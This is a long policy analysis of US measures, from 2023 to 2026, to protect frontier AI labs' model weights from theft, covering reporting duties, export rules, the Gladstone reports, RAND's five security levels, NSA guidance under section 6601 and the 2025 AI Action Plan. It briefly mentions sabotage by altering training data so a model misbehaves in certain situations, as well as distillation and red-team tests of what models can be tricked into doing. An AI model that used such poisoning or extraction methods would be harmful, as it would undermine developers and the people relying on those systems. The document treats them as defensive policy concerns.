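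Commerce never completed the formal repeal, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). It drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The conditions on storing weights were still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's published regulations that August. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The act requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress, and Commerce had not submitted the instruction.

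### The Gladstone assessments

The State Department instead paid outsiders to look into how well AI labs were protected. In late 2022 it gave a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises the government on AI risks. Gladstone published its report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024, after speaking to more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views.

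Gladstone reported that many technical staff privately thought their own labs could not withstand a sustained effort by a sophisticated attacker to steal their technology. It recommended strict government controls, including a legal limit on the computing power that companies could use to train a model without permission.

Gladstone's second report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, came out in April 2025. Its researchers talked to national security officials and data-centre operators, and visited a large data centre with former special forces personnel. They concluded that American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage, partly because many essential components came from China. They also described a security weakness that a former OpenAI researcher said the company had known about for months and not fixed. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared to be outdated.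 Gladstone said it had given the White House a fuller version, but there seems to be no public record that the government commissioned the report.

Anonymous interviews are a reasonable way to discover that a problem exists. Lab employees know things that outsiders don't, and many would risk their jobs by speaking openly. If several people at one lab independently describe the same security flaw, it probably exists.

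They are much less suitable for measuring how common or serious the problem is. Worried employees are more likely to agree to an interview, and a researcher who trains models may know little about what the security team has done. Readers can't tell how many of the 200 people worked at labs, how many of those criticised security, or whether those critics were all talking about the same company. Gladstone did not grade each lab on a common scale, such as the five security levels that the research institute RAND published two months after the first report. Gladstone also advises the government, so it might expect to gain work from the much larger government role in AI that it was arguing for.

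Gladstone's general conclusion is still plausible, since an intruder gained access to internal discussions at OpenAI, a leading lab, in 2023. But an official could not learn from the interviews which lab most needed help, or what help it needed.

### Voluntary access to models

The remaining approach was to ask the labs for access. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed its first agreements to test models before release, with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models in classified settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The Reuters reporter Rozen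 found that Commerce had removed the announcement from its website within days.

Officials often say that these tests examine a model's "security", which can be misleading because the tests don't show how easy the model would be to steal. CAISI concentrates on whether a model could help someone with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The news site teiss adds the risk that an adversary might corrupt the data used to train American models, which comes closer to the security of the lab. But none of this would reveal, for example, how many employees can copy the weights. The tests can show how much harm a stolen model could do, which is a good reason to guard the more dangerous models more closely.

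Trump's order of 2 June 2026 (Executive Order 14409) gave agencies until 1 August to design a wider voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says that a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an earlier outline had allowed 90 days, and that the final text rules out any licence or advance clearance requirement.

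The order's cybersecurity and insider-risk protections apply when the government gets access to a lab's model. They seem intended to reassure the lab that officials will protect the model, and do not involve officials checking how the lab itself protects it. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) advised companies to watch how the framework would handle trade secrets and model weights, which the order had left open.

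The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought agencies might use the review to extract concessions from developers, which could in principle include better security. It also noted that the order did not adopt the administration's earlier idea of a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models.

| Measure | Could a lab refuse? | What it could show about a lab's security | Position in late 2026 |
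|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 | No, if above the threshold | The lab's own description of how it protects its weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Export rule, 2025 | Yes, by keeping its weights at home | Yearly outside certification of data centres abroad | In the regulations but not enforced |
| Gladstone interviews, 2024 and 2025 | Yes, though its staff could still talk | Opinions and examples from unnamed people | Published |
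| CAISI agreements, from 2024 | Yes | Very little, because CAISI tests the models | In use |
| Pre-release access, 2026 | Yes | Very little, on the public description | Voluntary framework |

### Whether labs should have to report

Supporters of a compulsory duty can argue that a voluntary system is likely to miss the labs that most need attention, because companies with bad security have more reason than others to decline to describe it. If four companies have models of similar ability, a foreign state only needs to steal from the one with the weakest defences, however well the other three are protected.

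No such duty was in force in April 2026, so Senators Banks and Grassley had to write to the companies to ask basic questions about security.

Cost is a fairly weak objection, because even if BIS's estimate was several times too low, the burden would be small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. Deciding which companies to cover is harder. Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. A threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to what a spy would want. A lab that discovers how to train a strong model with little computing might stay below 10^26 operations because of the method that makes it a target.

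The more serious objection is that the reports would be worth stealing, because a file describing the defences of every leading lab would save an intelligence service a lot of work. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, which suggests that BIS had not decided this eight months after sending out the survey. The law it relied on restricts officials from publishing what companies tell them, but does not prevent hackers from stealing it. In 2023 a group linked to China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department was to receive the reports.

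A company's account of its own security could also give officials false comfort. Its lawyers can describe its security policies accurately while revealing little about whether staff follow them, and an official with no power to inspect would find it hard to check.

The abandoned export rule contained a partial answer to both problems. If an accredited assessor examined each lab every year and gave the government only the result, officials would have better evidence than a lab's own description, and a thief who broke into the government's files would learn much less. The assessor's detailed findings would still need protecting, but they could stay on the lab's premises. This would cost the labs more than filling in a survey. It would also require a standard for assessors to apply, and assessors who understand how to protect weights from a foreign intelligence service, and there are probably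 few such people.

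## Writing security guidance: the NSA bills and the law of December 2025

Assessors need a written standard for judging an AI lab's security, and the lab's engineers need to know what it would take to keep out a foreign intelligence service. In 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills that would have required the NSA to write this guidance, consult leading developers, report by fixed dates and publish a public version. The law that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 kept the duty to write guidance but dropped the other three requirements.

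### The AI Security Center

The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks and helps defend American ones, so its staff know much about how a capable state attacks. In September 2023 its then director, General Paul Nakasone, announced that it would bring its AI security work together in a new AI Security Center. According to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*, the Center aimed to help provide more secure AI to defence contractors and to national security systems, the government networks that carry classified or military information. These are mostly users of AI, and the companies that train the leading models were not yet an obvious part of the Center's job.

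Congress gave the Center a basis in law in December 2024, through section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025. Congress passes such an act most years to set policy and budgets for the intelligence agencies, and usually attaches it to the much larger defence act, which almost always passes. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, summarises the Center's two tasks. The Center had to write guidance on resisting "counter-artificial intelligence techniques", meaning ways to manipulate an AI system or extract information from it, and to promote secure use of AI among contractors and the managers of national security systems. The guidance might have covered some methods of stealing a model, but neither task was about protecting AI developers.

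### The House bill of June 2025

Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 11 June 2025 with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would require the NSA to write an AI Security Playbook through the Center.

The NSA had to identify weak points in advanced data centres and among the leading developers, concentrating on problems that ordinary computer systems don't have. It also had to work out which components or information would meaningfully help a thief build advanced AI. NSM-25's critical technical artifacts were usually specific to one model or a group of related models. The House bill had no such limit and named "core insights" about how to train, run and engineer advanced systems. Its wording easily covers a method that makes every model cheaper to train, which fits NSM-25's definition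 poorly.

The playbook covered only AI whose theft the NSA's director judged a grave threat to national security. The bill's examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or self-improvement. It defined theft broadly, to include hacking, insider threats and the "exploitation of public interfaces". Distillation uses the same interface as paying customers, so the definition seems to cover at least distillation campaigns that break a provider's rules.

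The bill would have required the director to engage with prominent developers by reviewing their security documents, interviewing experts, holding round tables and visiting the places where they build AI. This duty fell only on the director, so a company could have declined a visit. But a visit would have shown officials a lab's actual precautions, which they could not have seen from the written answers that Biden's order required. The bill also exempted these meetings from the law on federal advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings and a balanced membership. Labs could then have discussed their weaknesses frankly, but the public would have had trouble finding out which companies had shaped the advice.

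In its most contentious part, the bill required the NSA to identify any level of security that would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI. The NSA also had to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment, including how the project would protect model weights, control access, vet staff and respond to emergencies. Under the bill, the search for such security levels did not authorise or require any regulation.

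### RAND's five security levels

H.R. 3919 directed the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect AI models from states and other well-resourced attackers. That description fits the research institute RAND, which runs several such centres. RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024 and later a short summary titled *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*. The bill's drafters may have taken the word "playbook" from that title.

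RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to attack a model's weights. They sorted attackers into five groups by the skilled people, time and money each could put into a single operation. A system reaches a given security level if it could probably stop the corresponding group.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
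| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking units | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

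The levels make vague claims about security easier to check. A lab that calls its protection "state of the art" might mean that it could stop a criminal gang or China's best hackers, which is far harder. Level 3 covers insiders like Linwei Ding, who copied files from inside Google over many months.

RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of a lab's weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access the weights, and running a programme against insider threats. The highest security levels require much more, such as isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The abandoned export rule on model weights included a similar speed limit.

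RAND's researchers thought that no lab could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years and probably require help from the national security agencies. This explains why the House bill called for identifying which levels of security would require government involvement. If RAND is right, money and willing executives aren't enough to protect a lab against a determined superpower.

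The scale has limits as a guide to policy. It relies on experts' judgement about what would stop each group, and nobody has published a test in which a state's best hackers attacked a finished level 5 system. It also focuses on protecting model weights, so it helps less against a rival that hires a lab's researchers. The NSA could have improved the scale, because its analysts know from secret sources which methods foreign hackers currently use and how much effort they put into particular targets.

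### Who wanted the playbook

Two of the bill's four sponsors, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, led the House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards on AI, supported the bill too. MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”* quoted ARI's president, Brad Carson, who called the bill a first step toward making labs more secure. People who worry about AI safety have their own reason to oppose theft, since a thief can remove a model's safeguards and the developer can't correct or withdraw a stolen copy.

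The bill's text shows this second influence. It listed autonomy and self-improvement among the dangerous abilities, and directed the NSA to study companies' "preparedness frameworks" and "scaling policies", the documents in which labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic say what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. A bill only about economic competition with China would not have needed these provisions.

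ARI supported its case with Gladstone's finding that top labs were vulnerable to theft and to cheap attacks that could disable them for months. Gladstone's interviews could not show how serious the problem was at each lab. NSA staff who visited several labs could have compared them directly, which is an argument for the bill. But the bill covered only theft, so it did not require any advice on attacks that could disable a lab, which were the other half of ARI's concern.

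Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a related bill in November. Both sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, published by Kelly's office, they gave mostly national security reasons for the bill. Kelly wanted the NSA to spot attacks early, and Young said that foreign adversaries were racing to steal advanced AI. Kelly also connected the bill to his plan for making AI safe, transparent and accountable.

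### How the text changed in the autumn

The Senate Intelligence Committee originally proposed a research test-bed rather than a playbook. Section 607 of its intelligence bill for 2026 directed the Center to set up a shared facility where frontier AI companies and outside researchers could work on AI security, according to the committee's report, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (July 2025). Researchers might discover new attacks there, but a lab's head of security would still have to turn the discoveries into practical steps.

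The House Intelligence Committee preferred the playbook and put it into its own intelligence bill, H.R. 5167, as section 411. The version the committee sent to the full House on 28 November, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), repeated most of H.R. 3919 word for word. It kept the duty to visit developers and the hypothetical government project but dropped the request for the project's emergency plans. It gave the NSA 180 days for its first report, up from 90, and a year for its final one, up from 270 days. It also required the director to consult other agencies where appropriate, including the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI, which already dealt with AI companies.

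Kelly and Young's bill, S. 3202, changed more. It replaced the playbook with "security guidance" and left out the hypothetical government project, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* still called the guidance a playbook, as did many readers of the House version, but the word does not appear in the Senate's text.

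The senators kept a useful part of the government project. The House had listed weight protection, staff vetting, access controls and counterintelligence as things to consider when designing a secure government facility. The Senate bill required the NSA to give advice on nearly the same measures for protecting advanced AI wherever it was. A private lab could have used this advice much sooner than a description of a facility that might never be built.

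S. 3202 also added sabotage and the supply chain. Guarding against theft mostly means keeping secrets in, but a saboteur may not need to take anything out. He might alter training data so that a model behaves badly in certain situations, or damage the cooling equipment in a data centre. To catch tampering with training data, a lab has to check that its data, code and weights are what its engineers intended. Encryption and strict limits on outgoing traffic would not do this.

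The senators defined the supply chain to include the computers that train and run models, the data, and the software that developers build on. A lab may protect its own network well and still install a software update that a foreign intelligence service has altered. S. 3202 therefore covered attacks on a lab's suppliers that H.R. 3919 could easily have missed.

### What became law

Congress put the result into the defence act as section 6601, which adds a duty to the Center's functions under section 6504. The NSA must develop guidance to defend AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries", according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The guidance must also cover sabotage, and the section's wording on the supply chain closely follows S. 3202. The section's omissions are clearest in comparison with the original House bill.

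| | H.R. 3919, June 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose theft | States and other highly resourced actors | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Which AI | Advanced AI whose theft would gravely threaten national security, in the director's judgement | AI technologies, with a focus on "advanced" ones that the section does not define |
| What the NSA must identify | Weak points in advanced data centres and among developers; information that would help a thief build advanced AI | Weak points in advanced AI; parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary catch up or cause damage |
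| Sabotage | No mention | Must cover it |
| Consulting developers | Duty, with interviews and visits | Permission, if the developer agrees |
| Deadlines | Reports to Congress after 90 and 270 days | None |
| Publication | Unclassified guidelines for companies and a public version of the final report | Duty to publish, but the NSA may classify the guidance and choose who gets it |
| Government-run secure AI project | NSA must describe a hypothetical one | No mention |

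The narrower list of thieves probably matters least. A defence that stops a state's hackers will usually stop criminals as well, although following guidance written for state hackers may cost more than a small company can afford. In 2023 OpenAI believed that the man who broke into its messaging system was a private individual, but its security staff could still have used advice on keeping out spies.

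The loss of the duty to consult developers is more serious. The House bill would have required the NSA to look for weak points in developers and their data centres, but section 6601 refers only to weak points in the technologies. The NSA could comply by writing about AI systems in general, without learning how any frontier lab stores its weights. It can still visit labs, and an official who wants to write good advice has good reason to do so, but a director who decides against it would not be breaking the law.

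Congress also dropped H.R. 3919's definition of theft. That definition included the exploitation of public interfaces, so the NSA could hardly have left distillation out of the playbook. Section 6601 lets the agency decide whether distillation counts as theft. Omitting the definition avoids a difficult legal argument, but it also allows the NSA to write at length about the kind of copying that labs already report and say little about stolen weights.

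The law sets no deadline for the guidance. If section 6601 had contained the text of H.R. 3919, the NSA would have owed Congress a progress report by 18 March 2026 and a final report by 14 September 2026, counting from Trump's signature. Under the looser deadlines in H.R. 5167 and S. 3202, the reports would have been due by 16 June and 18 December 2026. In either case, people outside government could soon have checked whether a public version existed.

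A deadline doesn't guarantee that officials will act, but it makes it easier for Congress to complain when they don't. In its *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, the Senate Intelligence Committee published instructions it had agreed with its House counterpart. The committees complained that officials had not set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine, which the previous year's act had required, and had not responded to repeated questions about it. They gave the officials 30 more days. The committees could set a similar deadline for the AI guidance, but the public statement does not discuss section 6601. A classified annex gives more detail on what the committees wanted and could contain a deadline.

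Even so, section 6601 improved on earlier policy. NSM-25 set only a general policy of helping companies protect their AI, and Trump could rescind it with a signature, but he can't rescind a statute that way. Kraus (2026) argued in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that cybersecurity was one area of AI safety where the Pentagon and Congress seemed to agree, although the Pentagon was more willing to take risks elsewhere. Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, this agreement makes officials more likely to take the guidance seriously.

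### Objections

The NSA is an awkward adviser because its job of improving security can conflict with its job of hacking foreign targets. If its staff visited a lab and found a flaw in widely used software for running AI models, the lab would want the software's maker to fix it at once, but the NSA's hackers might want to keep it secret to use against a Chinese company. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several government agencies decide whether to reveal such a flaw. The current rules date from November 2017, and in 2026 senators were asking whether the process worked for flaws in AI.

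Distrust of the NSA also has a history. In 2014 the government's standards institute withdrew a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested that the agency had built a weakness into it. More recently, the American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA in April 2024 for documents about the agency's use of AI, FedScoop reported.

This is a good reason for engineers to examine the NSA's advice before following it, which is fairly easy when the guidance is published. Reducing the number of people who can copy a model's weights is sensible no matter who recommends it. Visits are riskier, because the NSA would learn details of a lab's systems and nobody outside could monitor what it learned. A lab might also lose foreign customers if they suspected it of giving an intelligence agency access to their data. Letting CAISI or CISA arrange the visits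 would reduce that suspicion, though both know less than the NSA about how foreign states attack.

The hypothetical government project raised the fear that the government would nationalise the development of advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans across all domains. A lab could reasonably worry that an NSA report on how to build AI in a government facility would make the government more likely to try it.

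The bill called only for a description of the project, and a careful description could just as well have shown that the project would be slow, expensive and unattractive to researchers. The description would also have helped in an emergency. If China were found to be stealing every new model, a president might want the most dangerous work moved to a government site within weeks, and officials would do this badly without a plan. The published record doesn't include the negotiators' reasons for dropping the project. The Senate bill had already left it out, and any version that mentioned it would have been harder to pass.

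The guidance is voluntary, so a lab that considers security too expensive can ignore it. However, making it compulsory from the start would have been a mistake, because nobody knew what it would contain or which measures would work at a reasonable cost. Official guidance is useful because other people can refer to it. Investors could ask a lab which recommendations it has adopted, and a defendant in a trade-secret case could argue that a company that ignored the NSA's advice had not taken reasonable measures to protect its information.

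Government purchasing could have a stronger effect. Kraus pointed out that the security standards under section 1513 of the same act will become requirements in the Defense Department's relevant contracts. Section 6601 does not require the department to use the NSA's guidance in those standards, but department officials would have little reason to write their own. If they adopted any of it, labs that wanted the contracts would have to follow those parts.

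### What the NSA has published

In November 2023, before any of these bills, the NSA endorsed *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, advice for AI developers produced under the lead of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA. The guidelines warned that an attacker could copy what a model does by taking its weights or querying it repeatedly. They covered every stage from design to maintenance, but in general terms that suited companies of all kinds, and did not explain how a frontier lab could resist a large operation by Chinese intelligence.

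The Center's first major paper of its own, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, followed in April 2024. The NSA wrote it mainly for organisations that run AI systems someone else has built. A hospital or defence contractor could use it to check a model before installing it, limit who has access, and watch for unusual behaviour. One short passage recommends storing model weights in an isolated part of the network, making the interfaces to them harder to exploit, and switching off unneeded hardware connections.

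That is good advice for a lab too, and it overlaps with RAND's. But a customer can lock down a finished model much more easily than a developer can, because hundreds of researchers at a lab may need to train, test and alter new versions every day, and each experiment creates another possible way to reach the weights. The paper did not address this problem, which is one of the "security challenges unique to protecting such technologies" that section 6601 now requires the NSA to identify.

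In May 2025 the Center, the FBI, CISA and foreign partners published guidance on the data used to train and run AI. It dealt mostly with keeping that data accurate and free from tampering. Its suggestions included recording where data comes from and using digital signatures to detect changes. A developer could use much of this to guard against sabotage, so the guidance partly covers a subject that Congress added later. It is less useful for stopping someone from copying a finished model.

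In December 2025, the NSA also joined CISA and foreign agencies in publishing principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control machinery in places such as power stations, water plants and factories. The agencies wrote the principles for the operators of those sites, who need to know what happens if an AI system makes a mistake and can leave the protection of the model's weights to the supplier.

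The September 2026 advisory on distillation is the clearest exception to this emphasis on users. The NSA and its partners addressed American AI developers directly and recommended ways to detect and hinder the companies allegedly copying their models. If distillation counts as theft, the advisory is guidance on protecting developers from theft, though not clearly by a state.

The advisory covers only a small part of what section 6601 requires. It gives no guidance on stopping an intruder who has reached a lab's internal network, or an employee who is copying the lab's training code. It also gives little guidance on sabotage or on suppliers of chips and software. The law allows the NSA to publish its guidance in parts, so the advisory could be one of them, but the agencies do not appear to have presented it that way.

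No general guidance under section 6601 seems to be public as of early December 2026, almost a year after the law took effect. The NSA may have written some and shared it only with labs whose staff hold security clearances, which the law permits. Or it may still be working on the guidance, since a year is not very long for a new and technical subject. But the bills would have required a public version, and without one, smaller developers and outside researchers can't use the advice or point out its mistakes.

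### The intelligence bills for 2027

In May 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill for the next fiscal year by 14 votes to 3, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the Center several more duties but would not set a deadline for the guidance under section 6601.

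Section 701 would give the NSA 180 days to start a three-year trial of sharing intelligence with AI companies. The NSA could tell them about signs of a break-in, attempts at sabotage and efforts to copy a model's abilities through its public interface. It would also need procedures for turning secret reports into a form companies can use, such as a summary that leaves out how the agency got the information. Security chiefs who hear classified warnings have long been unable to repeat them to their engineers, and these procedures would address that.

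The bill limits the trial to frontier AI developers that provide AI services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A lab without such a customer could not take part, even if its models were a likely target for spies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the trial more broadly, as a programme for frontier AI developers. The bill also says that the trial may not set standards or best practices, so officials could use it to warn a lab about a hacking group but would have to give general advice on defences elsewhere.

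Section 704 would bring back the research test-bed from the committee's 2025 bill. Companies could let researchers test their unreleased models there, and the NSA would have to give the companies guidance based on the results. The companies could decide whether to follow it. This would tie advice to evidence more closely than section 6601 does, because the NSA could base its recommendations on attacks that had worked in a test.

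Section 704 has drafting errors. It seems to amend the law as it stood before section 6601 existed. If Congress passed it unchanged, the list of the Center's functions would have two paragraphs numbered 4, and the rules for the theft guidance would mistakenly refer to the test-bed. Section 704 would also direct the NSA to use computing resources provided under Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. These errors would be easy to fix, but they suggest that the drafters reused the previous year's text without checking it against the new law.

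Section 710 addresses the conflict between the NSA's two jobs. The agency would have 90 days to report on whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can handle flaws in AI systems, including ones that let someone steal or extract a model. If the process proved inadequate, the director would have 30 days to set up a way to review such flaws. Because AI systems now find so many flaws, the senators also worried that software makers could receive more warnings than they can handle.

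The House committee approved its own bill on 20 July. The bill would "codify and expand" the Center's role and strengthen requirements to share information about threats to AI, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). The Center has had a basis in law since 2024, so the expansion matters more than the codification, but the committee does not explain in its summary what the expansion would involve.

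The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbied on AI and national security while Congress was working on the legislation, according to Legis1, a website that tracks Congress. Defence contractors and technology companies also lobbied on the bill. Neither committee's version appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January.

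## Helping companies protect themselves: the 2025 AI Action Plan

A lab can follow good written advice and still not know which foreign hackers are after it, or how well its defences would hold up against a state attack. Government agencies could help with both. In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration recommended that agencies work with AI developers on security, but left almost all the details open. More than ten months later, in NSPM-11, Trump ordered particular agencies to offer such help.

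### The plan's one recommendation

The plan's introduction sets out three principles behind all 30 of its headings, and one of them includes preventing the theft and misuse of American technology. But only one heading, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", deals mainly with the security of AI developers, and the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists one recommended action under it.

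To justify the item, the White House said the government had to work with industry to balance the spread of advanced AI against national security, and had to address security risks to American AI companies and to "talent, intellectual property, and systems". That list is broader than NSM-25's critical technical artifacts because it includes researchers and any know-how they carry from one model to the next.

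The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and appropriate intelligence agencies collaborate with leading developers so that the companies could "actively protect" their innovations from malicious hackers, insider threats "and others". The last phrase could cover distillation and foreign investment, which the recommendation does not name.

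The item has no deadline or budget and puts no duty on any company. It also doesn't name the FBI, which is strange because the bureau is the most obvious partner. Officials could still have included it as a member of the intelligence community.

Some of this vagueness is typical of the plan, since few of its other recommendations have dates or budgets either. White House officials expected to carry out the plan over the following six to twelve months, or by July 2026 at the latest, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The lack of a clear leader was more avoidable. The plan put three named agencies and an open-ended group of others in charge, so no single official had to answer for the result, and a lab's head of security would not have known whom to contact.

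### What the other security items protect

Several other items in the plan also concern AI security, but officials wrote most of them for someone other than the labs.

| Item | Agencies named | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing centre for AI threats | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Operators of critical infrastructure |
| Standards for high-security data centres | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, and the Commerce Department's standards institute, including CAISI | Military and intelligence users |
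| Keeping adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | None | Builders and users of American data centres |
| Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Intelligence agencies, Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices | Government decision-makers |
| Response to AI incidents | The standards institute, CISA, Defense Department and others | Agencies and critical services |

The high-security data centres are for running models on the government's most sensitive data. The plan calls for them to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly level 5 on RAND's scale. If a lab's model ran in one, that copy of the weights would be very well protected, but the lab's other copies would be no safer. Labs would gain more from the technical standards. To write them, officials and companies would have to work out how to build a data centre that can keep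 out a superpower, and labs could then use the same design themselves. NSPM-11 continued this work by giving officials until 3 September 2026 to write a roadmap for the government's computing needs, which was to include new high-security facilities.

The item on foreign equipment would protect labs more directly. The plan called for AI computing to run on American products, and for the supporting energy and telecommunications networks to be free of adversaries' software and relevant hardware. A spy could use hidden remote access in a network switch to get into a data centre, and a saboteur could use hidden access in the power supply to shut it down. Three months before the plan, Gladstone had warned about Chinese components in American data centres.

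This is also the item the government could most easily enforce. Geoff Gertz of CNAS, commenting on the plan, pointed out that a 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block such technology or set conditions on its use. He thought a long-awaited rule for data centres might be coming. His colleague Emily Kilcrease warned that tariffs on data-centre parts could slow construction, and a ban on Chinese equipment could do the same wherever replacements are scarce.

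The plan's order to gather intelligence on foreign AI projects, like the one in NSPM-11, would help an American lab mainly if the intelligence exposed a theft. Including CAISI makes that a little more likely. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS observed that the intelligence agencies focus on other countries while the Commerce Department focuses on the United States, and that their analyses are rarely combined. An analyst with both a description of a new Chinese model and CAISI's test results for American ones would be more likely to notice a suspicious resemblance.

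The plan's items on incidents cover failures of AI systems in important services. They include portable equipment for response teams and changes to CISA's instructions for handling incidents. Morgan Peirce of CNAS called them welcome but insufficient, because the government and companies had mostly just shared information and should also have been planning and training together. This criticism applies to theft as well. An engineer who notices someone copying a model's weights may have only minutes to choose between cutting off every customer and letting the copying continue, and will choose better if the lab and the FBI have already rehearsed the situation.

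### The information-sharing centre

The plan proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, to spread information about AI security threats across the country's critical infrastructure. It would resemble the groups that already pass warnings to banks, hospitals and water utilities. For example, it might tell hospitals that criminals had found a way to manipulate a widely used diagnostic system.

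A frontier lab would have a lot to contribute to such a centre, but the plan does not make clear whether labs would be members or what they would get in return. The plan also recommends that federal agencies share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with private companies in a more organised way. This recommendation has drawn less notice but may be more useful to labs. If an agency found a flaw in the software that labs use to run their models, all of them could be told about it.

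More than six months after the plan, government and industry were still discussing the centre. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" between them and said he did not know when it would finish, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He told the same industry event that the administration was committed to information sharing but wanted to "get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported. CyberScoop also covered his remarks but had published no later story about the centre as of July 2026. This is only modest evidence that the centre had not opened by then, though the opening of a body the White House had asked for would probably have made the news.

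Andersen had good reason to be careful about the relationship, because legal protection for companies that share such information was weakening. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information had expired four days before he spoke. Homeland Security also set up a new council, ANCHOR-CI, for talks between officials and critical infrastructure companies, but without its predecessor's liability protections. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, those protections had let executives discuss incidents as a group without worrying about antitrust law or regulators. The frontier labs had the same worry about sharing information on distillation. A new centre would do little for them without legal protection, which Congress could provide whether or not a centre was created.

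Labs could already report break-ins to the government without waiting for the AI-ISAC. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with technology companies. The playbook explained how members could voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, how the law protected what they shared, and what CISA would do with the information.

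### The partnerships ordered in 2026

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 turned the plan's recommendation into an order. It gave the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center. The White House text names six kinds of help:

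- **Threat intelligence.** Agencies could pass on the kind of detail that makes a defensive briefing useful.
- **Joint red-team exercises.** Government and company staff could test either what a model can be tricked into doing or how well the lab protects the computers around it. Only the second would show how easily a thief could reach the weights.
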